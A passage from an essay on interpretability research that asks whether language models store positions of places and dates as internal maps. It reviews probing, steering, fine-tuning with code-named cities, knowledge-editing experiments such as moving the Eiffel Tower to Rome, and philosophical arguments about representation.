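
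### Comparing two birth years or two latitudes

No published study appears to have run this full test on real places or dates. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues came closest in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024). They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model which of two people was born or died first, and which of two places was farther north. Heinzerling and Inui had left open whether models use stored birth years to make such comparisons.

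El-Shangiti and colleagues kept only the people and places whose year or latitude the model gave correctly when asked about each one separately. Using the same method as Heinzerling and Inui, they found directions that predicted these values with an R² above 0.8 for all three properties. They then shifted the activation of the second name in the question along the main direction, left the first name unchanged, and counted how often the answer switched between "yes" and "no".

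For births and deaths, the edits switched far more answers than random edits did. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave broadly similar results for births. These results are evidence against the plain attribute hypothesis for dates, because changing one person's stored year changed an answer about two people.

This evidence is incomplete because the researchers counted switches in either direction. Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Lionel Messi in 1987. If the model uses a timeline, moving Messi five years earlier should change the answer to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" from "yes" to "no", but moving him one year earlier, or any number of years later, should not. An edit that only made the model more likely to say "no" would also switch many answers. A stricter analysis would check whether an edit of a given number of years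 switches only the answers it should, leaving comparisons with people born long before or after the edited person unchanged.

The results for latitude were much weaker, with edits working only a little better than random ones. But the model could hardly do the task even without edits. Its best accuracy across ten wordings of the question was 56 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing and about 75 for births and deaths. So it could state the latitudes of two places correctly and still be almost unable to say which was farther north. This is what the attribute hypothesis predicts, at least for latitude in this model. Larger models may differ, and none of the questions asked about distance, longitude or whether one place lies between two others.

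### Objects above and below a table

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied positions given in the model's prompt, in sentences such as "The cup is above the table." They used a small Llama 3.2 model, 61 objects and six relations.

The relations formed a fairly regular arrangement once the activations were reduced to three dimensions. For instance, adding the direction for "above" to the one for "right" gave a direction 28 degrees away from the one for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full space, the angle was 67 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so the full activations contain some of this structure, but much less than appears in three dimensions.

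To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added one to the activation of the prompt's last token and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 cases.

| Relation | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several tokens. That doesn't explain why steering worked far worse for "behind", which is a single word.

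The researchers added the direction for "left" when the model was about to answer, so they may only have made it more likely to produce the word "left". The successes therefore don't show that the edits moved an object. A better test would edit the object's own token and ask about another object. If the cup is above the table and the book is to the left of the cup, moving the cup below the table should make the model place the book there too. If the model still places the book above the table, it isn't working out the book's position from the cup's.

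### A circle of months that the model doesn't add on

Research on months gives reason for caution when a model contains a map-like shape. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the months and the days of the week in circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the circle of months in the natural way, moving halfway round it to answer "What month is six months after August?"

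Researchers found that the model adds ordinary numbers rather than moving round a circle of months. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, it calculates 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. On a circle of twelve months, 14 and 2 are the same point, so if the model moved round the circle, its activations after the calculation should contain no trace of the number 14.

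Feucht and colleagues looked for that trace by copying activations between prompts. They searched for a small set of directions that carry the result of the calculation, then replaced only that part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. It gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never gave a month. Similarly, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce "February".

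The circle was present at the month's token. At the last token, where the model combines the month with the number, it didn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the calculation had taken place around layer 18. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 did most of the calculation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

So even if a model's activations form a clear geometrical shape, the model may not necessarily calculate with that shape. Editing the circle at the token for August might well have changed the answer, but this could be either because the model adds on the circle or because the edit changed the number that later layers read from that token. Telling these explanations apart would require a test for which they predict different results.

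The results still favour the map hypothesis over the pairwise one. The model gives August a position in a sequence and calculates within its layers, without writing out any steps, that February comes six months later. It doesn't seem to have memorised that fact. But the calculation combines one position with a number from the question. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions about the gap between two months, which would require comparing two stored positions.

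Their copying method would suit places well, because it doesn't depend on a probe's weights. Using only questions about single places, such as "Where is Paris?", a researcher could find the part of an activation that determines the answer. The researcher could then replace that part of the activation for Paris with the same part for Lisbon and ask for the distance from Paris to Berlin. If the model uses the same stored position for both kinds of question, its answer should rise from about 877 km to about 2,300 km. Under the attribute hypothesis, the answer to "Where is Paris?" would change to the coast of Portugal, but the distance would stay at about 877 km.

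## Adding a new place and seeing which relations follow

A model may have memorized any correct answer it gives about Paris and Berlin. To avoid this problem, a researcher can teach the model a few relations between a new place and familiar ones, then ask about relations it has never seen. The model should be able to infer these if it works out where the new place is, but not if it stores relations pair by pair.

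### Three circles on a globe

Suppose an unnamed town is 6,000 km from Quito, in Ecuador, and 8,000 km from Kampala, in Uganda. Each distance places the town on a circle around that city, and the two circles cross at only two points. Quito and Kampala are both almost exactly on the equator, so the points mirror each other across it. One is near 35 degrees north and 35 west, southwest of the Azores, and the other is equally far south, in the South Atlantic. If the town is also 2,300 km from Lisbon, it must be at the northern point, because the southern one is about 8,600 km from Lisbon.

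These three distances determine all the others. For example, the town must be about 3,450 km from New York. If a model has learned 5,000 cities, the three distances it is taught imply the other 4,997, as well as the direction to every city. A model with only group labels would get these roughly right at best.

A model could also pass such a test with a shortcut. Sintra is about 25 km from Lisbon, so a model that has learned the new town's distance from Lisbon can give the same figure for its distance from Sintra. By the triangle inequality, that answer will be wrong by at most about 25 km. The model only has to know that Lisbon and Sintra are close together. A good test therefore asks about places far from all those used in training, or about a different kind of relation, such as direction when the model has learned only distances.

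### City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave code names such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, continuing its training on a small set of new examples. Most examples gave the distance or compass direction between a code-named city and one of 500 real cities, all at least 2,000 km away so that no close neighbour could reveal the answer. They also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km and rounded it, so that the model couldn't match it to an exact figure it had memorised.

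Even with this noise, a least-squares fit to 500 such distances would locate a city to within about 10 km.

The researchers trained ten models, each with different code names. For real cities left out of the training and at least 2,000 km away, the models' distances were off by 283 km on average. The models could also answer kinds of questions that the training didn't include, without writing out any reasoning. When asked which city a code stood for, they named the right one 56 per cent of the time. Another question asked for a common local food and offered five options, four of them wrong answers from nearby countries. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. GPT-4 did better, with an average distance error of about 180 km.

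GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them. This suggests that the fine-tuned models inferred the cities' identities during training, not while answering the questions.

The answers about names and food are better evidence of inference than the distances. If 500 cities were spread evenly over the world's land, another city would typically be about 270 km from the nearest of them, so copying the nearest city's distance would usually give an error of less than 283 km. The models did worse on cities within 2,000 km of a code-named city, where they had no nearby city's distance to copy. Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble giving distances shorter than those in their training, which would also explain the result. To distinguish between the two explanations, a researcher could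 include short distances for some code-named cities and only long ones for others, so that all the models had practice at giving short distances.

### Recognising a famous city

Once a model has identified City 50337 as Paris, it can answer every other question from what it already knows about Paris. Even a model that fits the pairwise hypothesis could identify the city by finding the one whose remembered distances to Sydney, Santiago and Kinshasa best match those in the training data. It could then treat the code as another name for that city, without placing anything on a map. The instructions at the start of every example encouraged this inference by explaining that each code stood for a real city.

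Another result from Treutlein and colleagues suggests that the models were recognising cities rather than locating them. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart, roughly the same distance as London and Paris, which the model could tell apart. It had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small city in France. The researchers attribute these mistakes to a strong bias towards famous cities, so they used only famous cities in the main experiment.

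A model that names the wrong city may still have the right position. It could have placed the hidden city at Ankara and then named Istanbul, the most famous city in the area. Its answer for the distance from the hidden city to Tbilisi, in Georgia, should show which position it was using, because Tbilisi is about 1,020 km from Ankara and 1,320 km from Istanbul. Treutlein and colleagues don't report this comparison.

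In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B to see what fine-tuning changes inside the model. They found that fine-tuning a single layer did little more than add a vector in one fixed direction to the activations. Training a vector directly and adding it only at the tokens of the code name worked as well as the usual fine-tuning, or better. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the city, which other parts of the model use, and that the vector pushes the code name towards it.

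This supports the idea that the models recognise cities, though the evidence has gaps. For Tokyo, the method worked only in layers 14 to 16, and fine-tuning every layer produced almost no correct answers to the new kinds of questions. The tokens most closely associated with the Tokyo vector had no obvious connection to Tokyo. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the vector moves a position probe's estimate to Japan. If activations contain usable positions, a vector could in principle move a code name anywhere on Earth, including empty desert, but neither study tested a place that the model had no name for.

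### Seven tasks on a flat map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did test unknown places, using small networks trained from scratch. Their world consisted of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people. Each city's name was a random code that gave no clue to its location. The training data contained no coordinates, only the answers to geometrical questions about the cities.

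The questions treated the world as a flat map, with each coordinate equal to ten times the longitude or latitude in degrees. Paris is at (24, 489) and Berlin at (134, 525), so the distance between them is √(110² + 36²), or about 116. Park first trained a separate network on each of seven tasks, with a million training examples per task. The table shows how the cities' activations were arranged when reduced to their main components.

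| Task | What the network had to answer | Arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Threads |
| Angle | The angle formed by three cities | A sheet |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Arcs |
| Perimeter | The length of a route around several cities | Often a sheet |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | Separate regional clusters |
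| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of several others | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Whether two lines between cities cross | None, because the network failed to learn the task |

A linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from every network except the one for crossing. Judged by probing alone, the threads, sheets and clusters all contained the same map. Park concludes that a probe reveals only what the researcher looks for.

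Park compared networks using centred kernel alignment. Like representational similarity analysis, this method measures how well two tables of similarities agree, here one from each network. A score of 1 means the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size. Networks trained on different single tasks had scores as low as 0.48 with each other, and the distance network was the least like the others. Networks trained on two tasks each always had scores above 0.84 with each other, even when they had no task in common.

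Learning several tasks therefore pushed the networks towards a common arrangement. Training on any other task alongside crossing also made crossing learnable. When Park trained one network on all seven tasks, a recognisable world map appeared in its main components without a probe. This would be expected if the network used a single set of positions for every task.

### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

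Park then added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the same part of the North Atlantic as the unnamed town above. Park fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of one task, each involving at least one Atlantis city, and included some of the original examples so that the network wouldn't forget what it had learned. Park tested the network on all seven tasks with questions about Atlantis.

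Because the tasks have different units, Park converted the results to a common scale. For tasks with numerical answers, the formula is

score = log(error before / error after) / log(error before / error for ordinary cities)

If the error on Atlantis questions falls from 1,000 to 100, and the error for ordinary cities is 10, the score is log 10 / log 100 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the network handles Atlantis as well as any other place.

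Training the network on angles involving the Atlantis cities substantially improved its performance on all the other tasks. This is better evidence than the results for City 50337. The network couldn't have recognised the cities, because its earlier training included none in that location, and it couldn't have copied distances from their neighbours, because the new examples contained only angles. It must have learned something about the Atlantis cities that was useful for the other tasks.

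It is less clear how precisely the network located each city. The Atlantis cities are close together, with a standard deviation of only 3 degrees in each direction, so a network that learned only the location of the group could still give fairly accurate distances to Europe or America. A separate score for questions about two Atlantis cities would show whether the network learned more than that.

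Learning Atlantis through distances helped the network only with distance questions. Three distances are enough to locate a city on a flat map, and each Atlantis city appeared in about a thousand examples, so lack of information can't be the reason. Those examples covered roughly a fifth of the city's possible partners, so the network had probably not seen most of the pairs in a fresh set of test questions. It may have answered them by interpolating between the distances of neighbouring cities, without placing the new city among the old ones.

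Training the network on distances to Atlantis also made training on other tasks less effective at teaching it to use Atlantis, even though the distances were correct. Park fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone. All the pairs that did clearly worse than that included the distance task.

To find out what had gone wrong, Park fitted a probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the Atlantis cities. The probe's estimates were fairly close to the true positions when the model had been trained on angle and compass questions, but completely wrong when it had been trained on distance and perimeter questions. Across all the pairs of tasks, errors were nearly ten times as large when the pair included distance.

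A network that had Atlantis in its original training placed it as accurately as any other region, so the location itself wasn't the problem. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same difficulty with distance.

Park calls a task divergent if a network trained on it alone arranges the cities very differently from networks trained on other tasks. Distance is the clearest example. Park hypothesizes that fine-tuning on a divergent task stores new cities in "hidden spaces", parts of the activations that the task uses but that don't show up in a probe or a plot of the main components. The evidence is only correlational. The similarity between two single-task networks weakly predicted how well learning Atlantis through one task would help with the other. Park doesn't explain why distance is different.

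The result shows that good decoding for familiar cities doesn't guarantee that a network will put a new city on the same map. The network may use shared positions for all seven tasks, but fine-tuning on distances may store the new information somewhere else. Or the network may never have calculated distances from the positions that the probe finds. Park favours the first explanation and distinguishes how a network uses its representations from how training changes them.

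A researcher could decide between these explanations by setting a code's activation, without any fine-tuning, so that the probe decodes a position in the Atlantic, and then asking the model all seven kinds of question. If the model gives the right distances, it uses the shared positions, and the fine-tuning caused the earlier failure. Until someone tries this, a failure to infer new relations after fine-tuning is weak evidence against a map.

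It is also unclear how far these results apply to language models. Park's networks had only six layers and were trained only on geometry, so they were under far more pressure to develop shared positions than a model trained on ordinary text.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Researchers can also change the location that a model has learned for a place. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does this by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer. In one example, the edit changed the model's location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris.

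Their method treats part of the layer as a memory. The model computes a vector k, called a key, at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", and multiplies it by a table of weights M to get a vector that contains facts about the tower. To move the tower to Rome, the researcher searches for a vector v that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". They then change the weights so that k produces v. Leaving out a correction that protects other memories, the new weights are

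M + (v − Mk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The edit also affects other places. If another place has the key q, its output changes by (v − Mk) multiplied by kᵀq / kᵀk. If that ratio is 0.3 for the Louvre, the Louvre gets 30 per cent of the tower's change. The ratio depends on how similar the two keys are, and the formula doesn't include the distance between the places.

The table shows what should follow if the tower really were in the centre of Rome.

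| Fact | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Country of the tower | France | Italy |
| Distance from the tower to Berlin | 880 km | 1,180 km |
| Distance from the tower to the Louvre | 3 km | 1,100 km |
| Distance from the Louvre to Berlin | 880 km | 880 km |
| City of the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower | Paris | Paris |

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) includes instructions for rating the text that edited models write. These instructions give the lowest consistency rating to a passage that moves the Champ de Mars to Rome along with the Eiffel Tower.

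Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use "ripple effects" for the other changes that should follow from an edit. If a model is edited to place Rome in France, for instance, it should also place the Colosseum in France. They built a test with thousands of edits and asked about facts within two steps of each one. Some questions relied on the rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

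Three editing methods, including the one from Meng and colleagues, scored between 38 and 66 per cent on average. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better. For edits to randomly chosen facts, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 82.5 per cent with the prompt and 48.7 per cent with the edited weights. So the model could often work out the consequences of a new fact, but editing its weights didn't lead it to do so.

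In a sample of the wrong answers after weight edits, only 20 to 27 per cent repeated the old fact. In the rest, the model gave a different wrong answer or none. If the model stored each fact separately, as the pairwise hypothesis holds, and the edit changed only one, the related facts should have kept their old values. But the edit may have damaged nearby memories, so these results are poor evidence against the hypothesis.

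Later work suggests that such damage is common. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, the edits correctly changed 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed, but also disturbed 65 per cent of those that should have stayed the same. The disturbance was greater for facts whose keys were close to the edited one, as expected from the formula above. A change in the tower's distance from Berlin would therefore mean little unless the Louvre's distance from Berlin stayed the same.

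Distances may be especially hard to update because the model needs an extra step to combine the tower's new city with that city's distance from Berlin. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worst on two-step questions like this, and that accuracy falls further with more steps. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead describes logical consequences, such as the rule about nested locations, as the most difficult category. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found scores of 33 and 50 per cent for logical consequences in two models of a newer type, but these scores are based on only nine and eight edits.

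The criteria used by Cohen and colleagues don't cover distance or direction, and Meng and colleagues note that they did not investigate spatial knowledge. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) lists the features inside a model that are most involved in the tower's move to Rome, along with the text that activates each one most strongly. One responds to a passage about rival popes in Rome and Avignon. Another promotes the words "Bologna", "Padua" and "Ferrara", cities hundreds of kilometres from Rome. Associations with Italy would explain these features at least as well as a new position for the tower would.

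Even if all the distances in the table changed correctly, the edit wouldn't show whether the model was using a map or remembering facts about Rome. A model could replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Rome" and recall Rome's distance from Berlin, just as it can replace "City 50337" with "Paris". A better test would be an edit that puts the tower 400 km west of Rome. That point is in the sea off Corsica, about 460 km from Barcelona, while Rome is about 860 km away from Barcelona. No text gives the distance from this point to Barcelona, so a model that answered 460 km without writing out any steps must have calculated it from a position.

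## Deciding whether the structure represents the world or the text

Suppose a language model passes every test described so far. Its layers compare the activations for Paris and Berlin, and its answer about the distance between them changes when a researcher moves either activation. The activations would then work as a map, but it could be a map of the Earth or of how people use the cities' names in writing. The two maps would look much alike, because writers tend to mention neighbouring places together. They would differ wherever writing gives a misleading impression of geography, and a model that relied on the map of writing would make mistakes there.

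### The octopus and the cable

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. In their best-known example, which Williams retells, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English listens in and becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may be sensible, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the signal "coconut" with them. Bender and Koller think language models are in the same position.

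Williams points out that their example, which is about understanding language, raises a similar problem for internal representations. The octopus might arrange its signals so that "Berlin" is closer to "Warsaw" than to "Paris" without having anything that connects the arrangement to Europe.

Anders Søgaard replied in 2023 that structure can supply some of the missing connection. If the relations among words match the relations among things closely enough, there may be only one way to pair the words with the things. Suppose the octopus arranges four signals as points, spaced in the same proportions as Paris, Berlin, Warsaw and Madrid. There are 24 ways to pair four points with four cities, but only one fits. The two closest points must be Berlin and Warsaw, which are 517 km apart, and the two farthest apart must be Madrid and Warsaw, at about 2,290 km. The point in both pairs is Warsaw, so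 the point closest to it is Berlin, the point farthest from it is Madrid, and the remaining point is Paris.

This works less well for symmetrical structures. Twelve months evenly spaced around a circle fit the calendar in 24 ways, since any month can come first and the order can run in either direction, so we can't tell January from July from the distances alone. Real activations are less regular, which helps Søgaard's case.

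More seriously, the four points would also match anything else with the same shape, including a table of how often writers mention the four cities together, if those frequencies happened to mirror the distances. Newman's objection showed that a correspondence by itself is easy to find. Søgaard's reply makes it plausible that text contains enough structure to identify places, but it doesn't establish which of the matching structures a model's activations represent.

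### Sensitivity and success

In 2018, the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a way to choose among these correspondences. On his account, a correspondence can give a system's states their content if the system exploits it, which requires two things. First, the relation among the internal states must have the same kind of effect on later processing whichever states it holds between. Second, the matching relation in the world must directly help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks.

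An example about neuron colour shows why the first requirement is needed. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone pairs the neurons in a person's brain with towns so that redder neurons go with more northerly towns. The colours would then correspond to latitude, but they wouldn't represent it, because no process in the brain compares the colours of two neurons and acts on the difference. Williams takes the example of neuron colour from a paper by Shea.

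A rat's place cells are a more promising case. Each of these brain cells is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short route to a goal. If those models are right, the brain responds to a relation among the cells, and the rat reaches its goal because that relation matches how close the locations are to each other.

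Williams uses Shea's requirements to ask whether a language model's processing is causally sensitive to the relation among its activations, and whether its success depends on how well that relation matches the world. A system can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, the distances among a frog's brain states might happen to match the distances among some asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances among its states, how well it catches flies would not depend on the asteroids.

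As evidence of sensitivity, Williams describes work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the models they studied added a vector to an activation, changing the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other prompts, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and often it only raised the capital in the model's ranking of possible answers.

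This is good evidence that the models use a particular step between activations, but weak evidence about maps, because adding a fixed vector to one activation doesn't require the model to compare two places. Williams suggests that a model might calculate the step from France to Paris and then apply it to Poland, but he calls this extension somewhat speculative. He also says that researchers have to ask separately, for each relation, including distance, whether a model is sensitive to it. The experiments that edited one person's date and asked about two people support a partial yes for birth and death years, but the evidence for places is much weaker.

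### A match with the text instead

The second question is harder because text statistics have much the same structure as geography. The co-occurrence theory predicts this, and even cues as slight as British spelling carry some information about longitude. Williams therefore warns that a model might succeed because its activations match patterns in how people use words, and that the activations might match the world only because those patterns do. In his example, a model might use the contexts in which "turquoise" and "navy" occur rather than the similarity of the colours themselves.

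Barenholtz measured how much of the information about place and time in a language model's activations is also in simple word statistics. He used a linear formula to predict Llama-2-7B's activations from static word vectors, subtracted the predictions, and fitted a new probe to what remained. The subtraction removed a third or less of the variation in the activations, but R² for latitude and longitude fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the word vectors. For year of death, it fell from 0.78 to about 0.3. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference.

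So most of what a probe reads from the activations is also present, at least roughly, in the associations of the words in a name. But this doesn't show that the model's map is about words. Two surveyors who measure the same coast will produce similar charts, and subtracting one chart from the other would leave very little of the coast, even though both charts depict the coast and not each other. Similarly, word vectors and activations could overlap because both reflect where places are. The more specific problem Barenholtz notes is that both contain country membership, which may make up most of the overlap.

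### What training rewards

Williams argues that we can't tell what explains a model's success until we know what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model trained before the change also answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

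Williams decides which task a model has by looking at how it came to behave as it does, an approach he borrows from Shea's treatment of animals. A frog snaps at small black moving things, but evolution preserved the habit because those things were usually flies, which are nutritious. The frog's snap therefore counts as a success only if it catches a fly rather than, say, a black pellet.

During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts a language model whenever it fails to predict the next token of some text. This favors probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Many models are then trained further on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model. If the people prefer true answers, an answer's truth affects how the model changes. Williams concludes that pre-training alone gives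 a model the task of predicting text, whereas human feedback can give it the task of answering truthfully.

The Warsaw example shows a weakness in this argument. If most people haven't heard about Kraków, most of the people judging the answers won't have either, and they will reward "Warsaw". Human feedback rewards what the judges believe, which matches the truth only as far as they know it or check it. Few judges are likely to check the distance between two small towns, so a model's geography probably comes mainly from pre-training. A reward based on a database of coordinates would connect the model's task to the Earth much more directly.

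Pre-training may also reward accuracy about the world more than Williams's contrast suggests. Suppose a new travel guide says that Lille is 1,130 km from Gdańsk, a distance that no earlier text gave. A model that calculates the distance from accurate positions will predict the next token well. It is still predicting text, but it succeeds because its positions match the cities' real locations, which also determine the distance in the guide.

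Williams accepts that this can happen. He imagines a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the correct capitals and then change its answer to a likely mistake. Another model might go straight from country names to the city names that usually accompany them. Both models predict text, so knowing that a model does this doesn't tell us which method it uses.

He makes one factual mistake, writing that Gurnee and Tegmark trained language models on a special dataset of text about dates and locations. They probed existing models. The error makes their result seem less surprising than it was, since nobody had prepared those models to store locations, but his argument doesn't depend on the mistake. His modest conclusion, which seems right, is that training on text alone doesn't prevent a model from representing the real world, but the evidence so far doesn't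 establish that any particular structure does so.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident. They acknowledge that training directly pressures a model to produce plausible or pleasing text, not to represent the world or the truth. But they argue that a model can come to represent the world as a means of producing such text, and that training is enough like natural selection to satisfy theories that require representations to have an evolutionary history. They also reject the objection that a system needs senses or a body before its states can be about anything outside text.

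The main example of a network recovering something its training data never described is a small one that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board or the rules. Probes identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. But this example can't help to distinguish a representation of the world from a representation of the text, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the board. Geography is a better test, because a body of writing can suggest that two distant cities are close.

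### Whether "representation" adds anything

In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin (2021) doubts that structural representations play any distinctive role. The challenge is to say what a state must do inside a system to function as a representation. Facchin examines a demanding answer, modelled on paper maps, that sets four conditions. The state must share the structure of its target, the system must use that similarity to guide its actions, the state must be usable when the target is absent, and the system must be able to detect its errors.

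Facchin argues that even a smoke alarm can meet all four conditions. Imagine that fires in a building leave heavy, toxic fumes near the floor, where an alarm on the ceiling can't detect them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which charges while the alarm detects a fire and then keeps the alarm ringing for some time afterwards. A longer fire leaves more fumes and more charge, so the charge corresponds to the amount of fumes although the two never interact. A timer and a heat sensor can switch the alarm off if there was no fire, so the device can correct its errors. Yet the capacitor acts only as a battery, and an engineer can explain everything it does without calling it a representation. Artiga (2026) also doubts that the concept, on any interpretation, can play the role that recent work gives it.

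The argument relies on a broad idea of what it means to use a similarity. Facchin points out that a thermostat will malfunction unless its internal states follow one another in the same order as the temperatures they indicate, and he infers that the thermostat is sensitive to relations among its states. By that standard, a gazetteer would count as a map, because someone who looks up Paris and then Berlin needs the two entries in that order, but doesn't have to compare them. The map hypothesis requires a part that takes two states and responds to the difference between them. Neither the thermostat nor the smoke alarm has such a part, so Facchin's examples don't undermine the difference between a map and a gazetteer.

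His doubt about explanation is more persuasive. A researcher could in principle trace every step from the activations for Paris and Berlin to the answer "877 km" without mentioning what the activations represent. Saying that they represent the Earth, or the text, is useful only if it helps predict something the researcher doesn't already know. The most obvious thing it might predict is the direction of the model's mistakes.

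### Places where text and geography disagree

If a model's positions come from word associations, it should place Hollywood and Cannes too close together and Nouméa and Port Vila too far apart. Writers probably mention Hollywood and Cannes together often because of the film industry, but the two are about 9,800 km apart. Nouméa, in New Caledonia, and Port Vila, in Vanuatu, are only about 540 km apart, but English texts may seldom mention them together. A researcher would have to check these guesses by counting how often the names occur together in a large sample of text.

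Both errors could also come from uncertainty, because any unsure guesser tends to answer near the average, making long distances too short and short ones too long. The researcher therefore needs comparison pairs with the same true distances but ordinary associations. In the invented results below, the text-based distance is what a formula fitted to many other pairs predicts from the word associations alone.

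| Pair | True distance | Text-based distance | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart, closely associated | 9,000 km | 3,000 km | 7,800 km |
| Far apart, ordinary | 9,000 km | 9,000 km | 8,400 km |
| Close together, weakly associated | 300 km | 2,300 km | 900 km |
| Close together, ordinary | 300 km | 300 km | 500 km |

The model underestimates both long distances, but it underestimates the one between the closely associated pair by an extra 600 km. The text-based distances of the two pairs differ by 6,000 km, so the extra underestimate is 10 per cent of that difference (600/6,000). For the short distances, the figure is 20 per cent (400/2,000). Both figures would be close to zero if the model relied only on accurate geography, and close to 100 per cent if it relied only on word associations.

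The comparison pairs should also match the test pairs in whether they cross a border, because country labels could make two places in the same country seem closer than they are. The model should answer without writing out its working first.

The test should use places that texts locate correctly but associate misleadingly, for example by often mentioning them alongside distant places. If every atlas put an island 50 km too far north, a model would probably repeat the mistake. So would a person who had learned from the atlases, but their belief would still be about the island. Mistakes that come from false statements therefore don't show that a model represents text instead of the world. The test can only rule out particular text statistics as explanations, such as how often two names occur together. Sentences that state distances are also part of the text, and someone who counts them as text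 statistics can explain any correct answer that way.

Williams proposes an intervention to test whether the structure represents the world or the text. His examples are Australia and Nigeria, which texts probably mention more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja. A researcher could adjust the activations in one layer to match either the true capitals or the common associations more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. He would measure performance by how probable the answers are as text if the model has only been pre-trained, and by how true they are if it has also been trained with human feedback.

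By this standard, he finds two gaps in the experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved cities towards or away from their real coordinates. Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the true countries, although their models had only pre-training. They also varied only how closely the cities' positions matched geography, so they couldn't compare that effect with the effect of matching word associations.

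Lehmann and colleagues' tests on quantities such as river lengths provide partial evidence. They suggest that superficial cues, including word associations, affect small models more than large ones. If the same holds for places, a small model and a large one could have equally readable coordinates but make different kinds of mistakes.

Bhandari and colleagues collected distances between American cities from LLaMA-13B, and these produced a much better map than counts of how often the cities' names occurred together. This suggests that the structure represents the world rather than the text. But the counts were a weak baseline, and static vectors for Wikipedia articles capture geography far better. A stricter test would compare the model with those vectors, concentrating on the pairs of cities whose distances the vectors get most wrong.
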